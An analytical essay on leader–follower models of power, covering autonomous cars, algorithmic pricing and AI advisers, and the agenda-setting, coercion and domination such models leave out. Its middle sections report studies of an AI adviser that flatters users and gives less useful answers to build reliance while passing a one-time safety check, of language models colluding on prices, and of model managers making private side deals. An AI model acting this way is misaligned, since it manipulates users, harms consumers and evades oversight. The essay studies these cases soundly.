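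Millard-Ball expected automated cars to be slow in dense cities, which would push some trips towards walking and cycling. Cities could respond by putting up fences and prosecuting jaywalkers, or by giving pedestrians more streets. His model requires that pedestrians can tell which cars are automated, according to The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell*. He said in HERE's *Will autonomous cars really improve safety?* that the model was "certainly not a prediction".

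Later experiments have found people more careful than the argument suggests. In *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024), 92 per cent of participants facing a car that didn't yield let it pass before crossing. When a flashing icon identified the car as automated, slightly more crossed in front of it. When the car yielded, over 90 per cent crossed in front of it, but only once it had stopped or nearly stopped.

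These participants knew from experience that some of the cars wouldn't stop, whereas Millard-Ball had in mind a car that always does. This is common in the research. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle--Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) found that the car could either yield or keep going in 71 per cent of the studies it covered, and notes that people may walk straight into the road if they expect a car always to stop. Mixing the two behaviours keeps pedestrians cautious, which removes the confidence that Millard-Ball's argument depends on. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) used a physical vehicle in a controlled setting, and found that a version of chicken in which the two sides choose repeatedly as they approach each other could explain what pedestrians did.

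The clearest sign that the problem is real is that Waymo changed how its cars behave. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) described robotaxis that had become much less deferential, including one that police pulled over after an illegal U-turn. In the report, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *Waymo Data Indicates Dramatic Safety Improvements Over Human Drivers*, a senior director of product management explains that Waymo wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive". A professor in San Francisco saw one creep forward before a pedestrian had finished crossing, according to WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*. Waymo says it made the change because assertive cars blend in and are easier to predict.

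Creeping forward is an easy way for the car to take back some of the lead. It still won't hit anyone, but pedestrians can no longer be sure it will leave them in peace, and a small disturbance may be enough to make some of them wait. Waymo reports that its cars' rate of injury crashes involving pedestrians is 93 per cent below that of human drivers. This figure doesn't measure how the new style affects pedestrians, because it doesn't compare Waymo's current cars with its earlier, politer ones. It does suggest that a car can be far safer than a human driver without always giving way.

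### Prices that respond

A pricing algorithm commits a seller to a rule for responding to rivals' prices, while a price alone commits the seller only until the seller changes it. If the algorithm updates every hour and a rival updates once a week, the rival has to choose its price knowing how the algorithm will respond to it for the rest of the week.

In the earlier market, each firm has no costs and sells 8 units, minus one for every unit of its own price, plus one for every unit of the other firm's price. Suppose also that customers won't pay more than 20 for either product, and that one seller changes its price slowly while the other owns an algorithm.

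| Algorithm's rule | Slow seller's price | Algorithm's price | Slow seller's profit | Owner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (both choose at once) | 8 | 8 | 64 | 64 |
| Best response to the slow seller | 12 | 10 | 72 | 100 |
| Match the slow seller | 20 | 20 | 160 | 160 |
| Undercut the slow seller by 6 | 20 | 14 | 40 | 196 |

An algorithm that plays a best response does only what its owner would want anyway. With such an algorithm, the slow seller leads and both sellers gain, as in the earlier example of price leadership. Matching the slow seller's price, by contrast, is a real conditional commitment. The slow seller then can't win customers by cutting its price or lose them to its rival by raising it, so it raises its price as far as customers will bear.

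The last rule, undercutting, is a threat. If the slow seller charges 8, the algorithm charges 2 and earns its owner 28, although a price of 8 would have earned 64. The slow seller would make only 16, so it charges 20 instead and makes 40. Customers buy 16 units in every row. They pay 128 in total without an algorithm. With one, they pay 172 under the best-response rule, 320 under matching and 236 under undercutting, even though the sellers never have to agree on anything.

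Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, found the second pattern in the online market for allergy medicines. Some large American retailers changed prices hourly and others weekly. The faster retailers reacted to the slower ones' price changes and charged less for the same products, just as the algorithm charges 10 against the slow seller's 12. In their model, this difference in speed raises prices above the level of the simultaneous game even though every firm is competing. Their *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (2025) describes a case closer to the last row, in which one firm has a faster algorithm and can commit for several periods. Against a rival that considers only short-run profit, that firm can raise prices substantially on its own and earn more than its share of what a cartel would make.

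Sellers can also reach high prices without threats. In the model in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), one seller commits to a no-regret learning algorithm, and the other then sets the prices that earn it the most against that algorithm. The resulting prices are close to a monopolist's, although neither seller punishes the other. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that language models setting prices against each other reached prices above the competitive level without any instruction to collude.

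The best-known market evidence doesn't quite fit the picture of a single leader. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations. Margins rose, at drivers' expense, after stations adopted pricing software, but only where they had competitors, and in places with two stations only when both had adopted it. In the table above, one algorithm is enough. The petrol results look more like two algorithms adapting to each other than like one seller leading another. The researchers had to infer which stations had adopted the software from sudden changes in how they priced.

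### Advice that builds reliance

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, August 2026) argues that the danger from an adviser lies in a long relationship, even though people are free to ignore its advice in any single exchange. For example, someone asks an assistant for directions, finds that it is usually right, stops checking, and a year later can't find the way alone.

In Oberman's model, a person follows the advice with probability ε in each round and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. This reliance changes over time:

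next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε).

Here δ is the rate at which reliance fades, and η is how strongly the latest message builds it. A plain answer has an η of zero, while flattery or a reply that leaves the person needing to come back has a positive η.

Oberman defines the adviser's power as the furthest its messages can move the person's behaviour from its default. In a single round, if the advice differs from what the person would have done, this is exactly ε, as is Dahl's measure. The person's power is what they can secure for themselves whatever the adviser says. The first result is a lemma showing that as ε rises, the adviser's power never falls and the person's never rises, provided the adviser can recommend anything the person could have done unaided.

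The first theorem gives a condition under which an adviser gains by building reliance. The adviser is assumed to be rewarded for approval, and people who rely on it are assumed to approve of it more. Each unit of ε adds α to its reward in every round. A message that builds reliance is slightly less useful, so it lowers approval by *c* now. If reliance doesn't fade, the first such message increases the adviser's total discounted reward when its discount factor is above *c*/(αη + *c*).

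In Oberman's example, α = 1, *c* = 0.1 and η = 0.01, which puts the threshold at about 0.909. An adviser with a discount factor of 0.95 is patient enough to cultivate reliance, which it does for 64 rounds, until ε reaches about 0.47. After that it only answers. With a discount factor of 0.99, it cultivates reliance for 229 rounds, until ε reaches about 0.9.

Now suppose a reset wipes out the reliance at the end of each session. The first cultivating message lowers the adviser's payoff by 0.1 and raises it by 0.01, before discounting, in each later round. In a session of 15 rounds the discounted gains add up to 0.097, so the adviser never cultivates reliance. In a session of 16 they add up to 0.102, so it sends the first message. No later message in that session is worth sending, so reliance rises to only 1 per cent and stays there, and large effects need much longer relationships.

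The second theorem concerns a safety check made once, at launch. Suppose the check requires that no message move the person's behaviour by more than the current ε. Every message passes, because ε is defined as the most that any message can move it. Meanwhile, the adviser raises ε. Oberman proves that no limit that depends only on the starting level of ε and ignores the adviser's patience can rule out losing almost everything.

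Two other safeguards do better. With a fixed cap on ε, the value a person can guarantee themselves falls by at most the cap divided by (1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.95 and payoffs are at most 1 per round, the total discounted payoff is at most 20. A cap of 1 per cent then limits the loss to 4, but a cap of 5 per cent limits it only to 20, which guarantees nothing. The other safeguard is to make the session short enough to remove any reason to cultivate reliance. Neither safeguard reverses the effects of bad advice a person has already followed.

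The theorems depend on two assumptions that Oberman doesn't test: that reliance by itself raises approval, and that people either obey the advice or act as though they hadn't heard it. The judge in the persuasion game reasons about what the prosecutor's report reveals and is never worse off on average for having read it. Oberman's person can't reason this way, and so isn't really a follower who responds optimally. Real users presumably sometimes reason about the advice and sometimes just obey or ignore it.

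### Language models in charge

Language models have also played the leader. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) had groups of five models play a public goods game for 20 rounds. Each model received 20 tokens per round and could contribute any number to a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and shared it equally, so a contributor got back only 0.32 tokens for each one it put in. In some versions, one model was a manager that saw everyone's contributions and could then spend its own tokens to punish or reward other models. Each token it spent took three tokens from another model or gave it three.

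A worker gains 13.6 tokens by contributing nothing instead of 20. A manager can cancel that gain by spending 5 tokens to take away 15 from the worker. But by then the round's contributions have already been made, so punishing only costs the manager tokens. The manager's power therefore rests on a threat, and only its own disposition and the remaining rounds bind it to carry that threat out.

Seyedin and colleagues credit managers with turning free riders into contributors. But the groups with managers could also exchange messages, while the groups they were mainly compared with had neither managers nor messages. A separate experiment that allowed messages without a manager complicates this explanation. The table gives the share of turns in which a model contributed anything.

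| | Grok 3 | Qwen Plus |
|---|---|---|
| No messages, no manager | 16% | 0% |
| Messages, no manager | 95% | 62% |
| Messages and a manager | 100% | 56–76% |

Most of the improvement seems to come from talking. The manager adds a little for Grok and perhaps nothing for Qwen, which kept breaking its promises under the manager.

Changing the rules of the manager's job had a clearer effect. When the job paid nothing, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen made private deals with other models. With a salary of 5 tokens per round, every model except GPT-4o made them. Single-model groups never voted a manager out in 27 elections. This is weak evidence about how a model would manage people, because all the followers were models and the models tested were well behind current ones.

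In bargaining with people, models have so far made little of moving first, to judge by GPT-5.4's generous opening offers in the Osaka experiment.

### Whose commitment it is

When an AI system steers a car, sets a price or gives advice, it may serve its own aims, those of the company that built it or those of whoever deployed it. To find out which of them leads, we can change one party's aims, hold the others' fixed, and see whether the people dealing with the system behave differently.

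By this test, the leader in the driving studies is mostly the developer. Sadigh's car slowed drivers down or let them through depending on a bonus that the researchers chose. When Waymo decided to make its cars more assertive, the change affected pedestrians across whole cities, an influence that a passenger in a hurry doesn't have. After the illegal U-turn, a Waymo operator answered the police through the car's speaker.

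The car still does part of the leading. Its engineers committed it to an aim and a way of planning, but the car itself came up with backing up at the junction. Similarly, the duopoly owner who hires a manager paid on revenue chooses the incentive, and the manager chooses the output.

A seller who uses a pricing algorithm usually chooses its rule, and the seller keeps the profit. But many sellers buy their software. If one vendor supplies several competitors and most of them keep the default settings, prices across the market would depend on the vendor's aims and hardly at all on any one seller's.

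Leadership is divided differently when an AI system gives advice. In Oberman's model, the same adviser with the same training gives plain answers in short sessions and cultivates reliance in long ones. The developer decides what to reward, but whoever sets the session length and what the adviser remembers determines whether cultivating reliance increases that reward. Sometimes that is the user, who can start a new conversation. Testing the adviser alone would miss the effect of session length and memory.

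A model would be the leader in its own right if it made commitments that served neither its developer nor its user. The private deals in Seyedin and colleagues' game are not a clear example, even though no one told the models to make them. The experimenters chose rules that gave the models a channel for such deals and a salary worth winning, and that choice explains the deals at least as much as any aim of the models' own.

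The roles can also be nested. A user who sends a language model to haggle over a used car decides what it should ask for and may set a price it must never exceed. The developer has already decided whether the model will bluff or make threats on a user's behalf. The user leads the seller, but can make only the commitments the developer allows.

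## What leader–follower models leave out

Leader–follower models take as given who leads, what each agent can do, what each agent wants, and what the leader knows about the follower. Each of these can itself be a source of power. For example, a developer may decide which threats a model is allowed to make on a user's behalf before any bargaining starts.

### Who gets to lead

In the duopoly, one firm simply had the lead. In 1990 the economists Hamilton and Slutsky proposed a game in which the firms choose when to move, and Huck, Müller and Normann (1999), in *To commit or not to commit*, tested it in the laboratory. There are two production periods before the market opens. A firm can commit to an output in the first period without knowing whether its rival is doing the same. Or it can wait, see what the rival has done, and then choose. If both wait, they play the simultaneous game. With only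 the leader's output of 12 to commit to, the profits are:

| | Second firm commits to 12 | Second firm waits |
|---|---|---|
| First firm commits to 12 | 0, 0 | 72, 36 |
| First firm waits | 36, 72 | 64, 64 |

In two equilibria, one firm commits and the other waits. If firms can commit to other outputs, there is also an equilibrium in which both produce 8 in the first period. Hamilton and Slutsky exclude this equilibrium because waiting is never worse than committing to 8 and is sometimes better. Their theory therefore predicts that one firm will lead, but not which one.

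The whole-number version that Huck and colleagues used has another equilibrium, in which each firm commits to 10 with probability 2/5 and otherwise waits. Each firm then expects 58, less than the 64 it would get if neither could lead. Being able to lead hurts both firms in this equilibrium, as being able to throw out the steering wheel did in chicken.

Thirty students in Berlin played this game for 30 rounds with changing partners. Only 24 of the 445 outcomes, or 5.4 per cent, matched the predicted leadership. In 64 cases both firms produced 8. The students moved early 61 per cent of the time, but only about a tenth of those early moves were outputs of 12. Early movers who chose 12 earned an average of 32.5, because they ran into other early movers or into followers who punished them, while those who chose 8 earned an average of 59.4. When Huck and colleagues cut the choice to three outputs,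 leadership was just as rare and 45 per cent of outcomes were those of the simultaneous game, so confusion alone doesn't explain the students' behaviour.

Two identical firms may have no way to agree on who should lead. *Playing Cournot although they shouldn’t* (Fonseca, Huck and Normann, 2005) tested firms with different unit costs, 6 and 8. Committing is less risky for the lower-cost firm, so in theory it should lead. It led in 94 of 300 cases, but the other firm led in 53, and they moved in the same period in the remaining 153. When the lower-cost firm moved early, it produced 9 units on average instead of the predicted 13.

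In Hamilton and Slutsky's second version, firms commit to a production period and learn each other's choice before setting outputs. Producing early is then better whatever the rival does, so neither firm should wait. Yet Fonseca, Müller and Normann (2005), in *Endogenous Timing in Duopoly*, found that players still chose to wait 28 per cent of the time in the last ten rounds, and almost half the time when partners stayed together. People seem to wait too often in this version, and to compete for the lead when theory predicts that one of them will wait.

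The most successful repair so far drops the assumption that everyone reasons equally far ahead. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Behavior in the Action Commitment Game* (Carvalho and Santos-Pinto, 2013) showed that with a realistic mix of shallow and deep reasoners, the predicted leadership disappears. Players mostly move simultaneously, though some move first and commit to outputs between 8 and 12. The leader's gain of 8 in the duopoly is therefore the value of already being the leader, and is a poor guide to what a firm can expect if it has to compete for that position.

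### Options somebody has already removed

In his study of New Haven, Dahl looked at who prevailed in important city decisions and concluded that no single elite ran the city. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that people also exercise power by keeping issues from coming up for decision. For example, a citizens' commission never vetoed the mayor's proposals, which Dahl took as evidence that it was virtually powerless. Bachrach and Baratz replied that it might equally have been so powerful that the mayor proposed nothing it would dislike.

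Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, described "nondecision-making", the practice of confining decisions to safe issues by manipulating a community's values, institutions and procedures. A payoff table lists only the options that remain after this process, so it doesn't show any power that an agent used to remove the others.

This invented game shows what such a table can hide. An employer can treat a worker fairly or harshly, and the worker can stay or leave.

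| | Worker stays | Worker leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Employer is fair | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Employer is harsh | 5, 1 | 0, 2 |

Without commitment, the worker expects harsh treatment and leaves, so the employer gets 0. If the employer commits to being fair half the time, the worker expects 2 from staying and therefore stays, and the employer gets 4. Now suppose the employer first confiscates the worker's identity papers, so that leaving is worth only 0.5 to the worker. The worker then stays even when harsh treatment is certain, and the employer gets 5 without committing to anything.

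| Value of leaving to the worker | Employer's payoff without commitment | Employer's payoff with its best commitment | Leader's gain | Worker's payoff under that commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

The leader's gain is zero in the last row, where the worker is worst off and the employer best off, so it is a poor measure of the employer's power. Commitment and confiscation are partly substitutes here. If a worker could leave for 2, taking their papers is worth 5 to an employer that can't make a believable promise, but only 1 to an employer that can.

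The natural extension adds an earlier move in which the leader can spend resources to worsen the follower's alternatives. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) does this for forced labour. The employer commits to a contract that sets wages and punishments for high and low output, and at the same time chooses a quantity of "guns", which represents guards, confiscated documents, courts that favour the employer and anything else that makes refusing worse for the worker. A worker who refuses the contract gets the value of the outside option minus the quantity of guns.

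In the model, guns always raise the worker's effort and always lower total welfare. Employers use fewer guns on workers with better outside options. The employer pays wages when output is high, so it pays more often when the worker puts in more effort, and guns let it avoid some of those payments. A worker with good alternatives works less hard in equilibrium, so the employer saves less by using coercion.

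A good exit option isn't always enough to protect the follower. In the model in Clark, Golder and Golder's *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (2017), a government has taken a benefit worth 1 from a citizen. The citizen can accept the loss and get 0, leave, or protest at a cost. If the government ignores the protest, the citizen can still leave. The government returns the benefit only if the citizen would rather leave than stay without it and the government values the citizen's loyalty at more than 1. Suppose leaving is worth 0.3 to the citizen, protest costs 0.2, and loyalty is worth 2 to the government. The citizen protests and gets 0.8, while the government gets 2. If the government closes the border, the citizen accepts the loss and gets 0, while the government gets 3.

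An observer who sees only quiet citizens can't tell whether the government depends on them. In Clark and colleagues' example, most observers thought East Germany's government was stable and fairly independent of its citizens until Hungary opened its border with Austria in May 1989, which gave East Germans a way out.

### Changing what the follower wants

Leader–follower models leave out what the political theorist Steven Lukes called the third dimension of power, in which the powerful get others to want what suits them, so that no conflict arises. His first two dimensions are prevailing in open conflict and controlling the agenda. The models exclude the third because they fix the follower's payoffs at the start. Even a disclosure policy changes only what the follower believes.

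Suppose the leader in the game with four outcomes could use years of advertising or schooling to make the follower value Up and Right at 2 instead of 0. The follower would then answer Up with Right, and the leader would get 3, its highest payoff, without committing to anything, so its gain from commitment would be zero. The follower's payoff would rise from 1 to 2 by its new preferences but fall from 1 to 0 by its old ones. Dahl's measure would also depend on whether we compared the follower's choice with its past behavior or with what it would now do without any commitment. The leader would have changed that choice completely by the first comparison and not at all by the second.

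A model can let the follower's preferences change in response to the leader's actions, much as reliance grows in Oberman's model of advice. Such a model would predict what the leader does. To judge whether the follower is worse off as a result, we would still have to choose between the old preferences, the new ones and those the follower would have had without the leader's influence, and the game gives no basis for choosing. Preferences are also hard to observe, because people who seem content under a powerful leader may only be pretending.

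### Several possible followers

In most of the games so far, the leader also knows the follower's payoffs. In a Bayesian Stackelberg game, the leader knows only the follower's possible types and how likely each is. The leader makes one commitment, and each type plays its own best response.

Suppose the follower in the game with four outcomes might be a reluctant type, which values the outcome (Down, Right) at 0.25 instead of 1. The ordinary type plays Right if the leader plays Up with probability at most 0.5, while the reluctant type plays Right only if that probability is at most 0.2.

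| Probability of Up | Ordinary type | Reluctant type | Leader's payoff if 10% of followers are reluctant | Leader's payoff if 30% are reluctant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Right | Right | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | Right | Left | 2.3 | 1.9 |

If reluctant followers make up less than 15 per cent, the leader does best to ignore them. Otherwise it should make the more cautious commitment, which gives the ordinary type 0.8 from playing Right, compared with 0.5 if the leader knew its type. The ordinary type gains because the leader can't tell it apart from a reluctant one, even if it does nothing to disguise itself.

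Finding the best commitment is easy with two types and two actions. With several types, solving one linear program per follower action is no longer enough, because a commitment that makes one type play Right may make another play Left. The leader has to consider every combination of the types' responses, and ten types with ten actions each have ten billion combinations. Conitzer and Sandholm proved in 2006 that the general problem is NP-hard. ARMOR's software handles all its attacker types in a single program, with yes-or-no variables for each type's response. This avoids listing every combination, but the program can still take very long to solve as the number of types grows.

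### Followers who act together

With several followers, the usual model assumes that each responds independently, which can make a weak leader look strong. For example, a landlord demands 1 from each of ten tenants but can evict only one, chosen at random from those who refuse. Eviction costs a tenant 5, so a tenant who expects the others to pay will pay too. But if all ten refuse, each expects to lose only 0.5, so refusing together is also an equilibrium.

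The landlord can rule this out with a conditional commitment. He publishes a list of the tenants and binds himself to evict the first person on it who refuses.

1. The first tenant would certainly be evicted for refusing, so she pays.
2. The second knows this, which makes him the first refuser if he refuses, so he pays too.
3. The same reasoning reaches all ten. The landlord collects 10 and evicts nobody.

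If all the tenants refused, they would lose only 5 between them. But the first tenant would bear the whole loss, so she would refuse only if the others agreed to compensate her. If they made a binding agreement to share the loss equally, each would lose 0.5, and the landlord could collect at most 5 in total, half of what he gets from tenants who act alone. Modellers can allow for this by requiring that no group of followers could do better by changing their choices together, and by specifying whether the group's members can pay one another and enforce their agreements, since the landlord's power in this example depends on that.

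Leaders can also turn followers against one another. Acemoglu and Wolitzky mention work by Basu, and by Naqvi and Wemhöner, in which a landlord gets other people to ostracise any tenant who rejects his terms. They also mention a model by Genicot in which workers may voluntarily enter bonded labour. Each worker who does so prefers it to the alternatives, but workers as a group would be better off without the option because other forms of credit would then develop. Removing an option can therefore help followers if its presence keeps better options from developing.

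### Whether the leader has the right

A payoff table doesn't show whether the leader is entitled to lead. Bachrach and Baratz describe a sentry who points a gun at a man in uniform and orders him to halt. If the man halts for fear of being shot, the sentry has power over him. If he is a soldier who believes that people should obey sentries, they call it authority, because he would also have halted for an unarmed sentry. Halting is the best response in both cases, so they look the same as long as the sentry is armed.

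Consent is just as hard to read from behaviour. The coerced workers in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model all accept their contracts.

The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of domination distinguishes leaders by who controls their power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry explains that, on this account, a person is free if nobody has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in their affairs, so even a slave with a kindly master is unfree.

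In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. A landlord might instead lock a tenant's cupboard without asking and apply the same rule. Tonight both leaders, Bob and the landlord, are bound by that rule, both followers go without a drink, and we can suppose that all the payoffs match. But only the landlord dominates the follower, because from tomorrow the landlord could extend the notice period to a week and the tenant would have no say, whereas Bob answers to Andrea for what he does with the keys.

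Some critics argue that freedom from domination is just a secure expectation of being left alone. If so, a model could capture it by including the chance of future interference in the follower's expected payoff. Pettit answers that a reliably kind master also provides this security but is still a master. De Luca's measure of potential power comes closer to capturing domination because it counts harm the leader could do but doesn't, though it omits who controls whether the leader does that harm.

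Republican theorists disagree about what makes power arbitrary. Some say power is not arbitrary if effective and commonly known rules constrain it, while others say the people subject to it must control it themselves. Commitment is an awkward case for the first view because a player who has committed to an extortionate strategy follows a fixed rule and has no discretion left, but chose that rule freely and for their own benefit. The test has to apply when the leader chooses the rule, which is also when a Stackelberg leader uses its power.

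Neither view makes injustice part of the definition of arbitrary power. By contrast, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination treats domination as an unjust or morally illegitimate form of power. On that definition, we must decide whether the landlord's rule was legitimate before we can say whether he dominated his tenant.

### The case for a narrow model

Modellers can answer that they leave things out on purpose, to isolate the effect of one source of power. They can also add many of the omissions back as earlier moves, such as choosing when to commit or whether to confiscate a worker's papers. Debnam (1975) argued similarly against Bachrach and Baratz in *Nondecisions and Power*, claiming that the analysis of decisions can meet every requirement of their concept of nondecisions.

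Adding an earlier move to the game works well when somebody decided to remove an option, but less well when nobody did. Bachrach and Baratz point out that people may dominate a city without being aware of it, because no one has seriously challenged them. A modeller can still compare the game with and without the missing option, but there is no earlier decision to add as a move. Adding moves also doesn't help to represent a leader's right to lead, since two leaders with identical payoffs stay identical in the model however many moves come before the game.

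Even where the reply succeeds, the share of power credited to each source may depend on the order in which the sources are added. When leaving was worth 2 to the worker, the employer got 0 with neither commitment nor the worker's papers, and 5 with both. If the employer gains the ability to commit first, commitment accounts for 4 of the 5 and confiscation for 1. If it takes the papers first, confiscation accounts for all 5.
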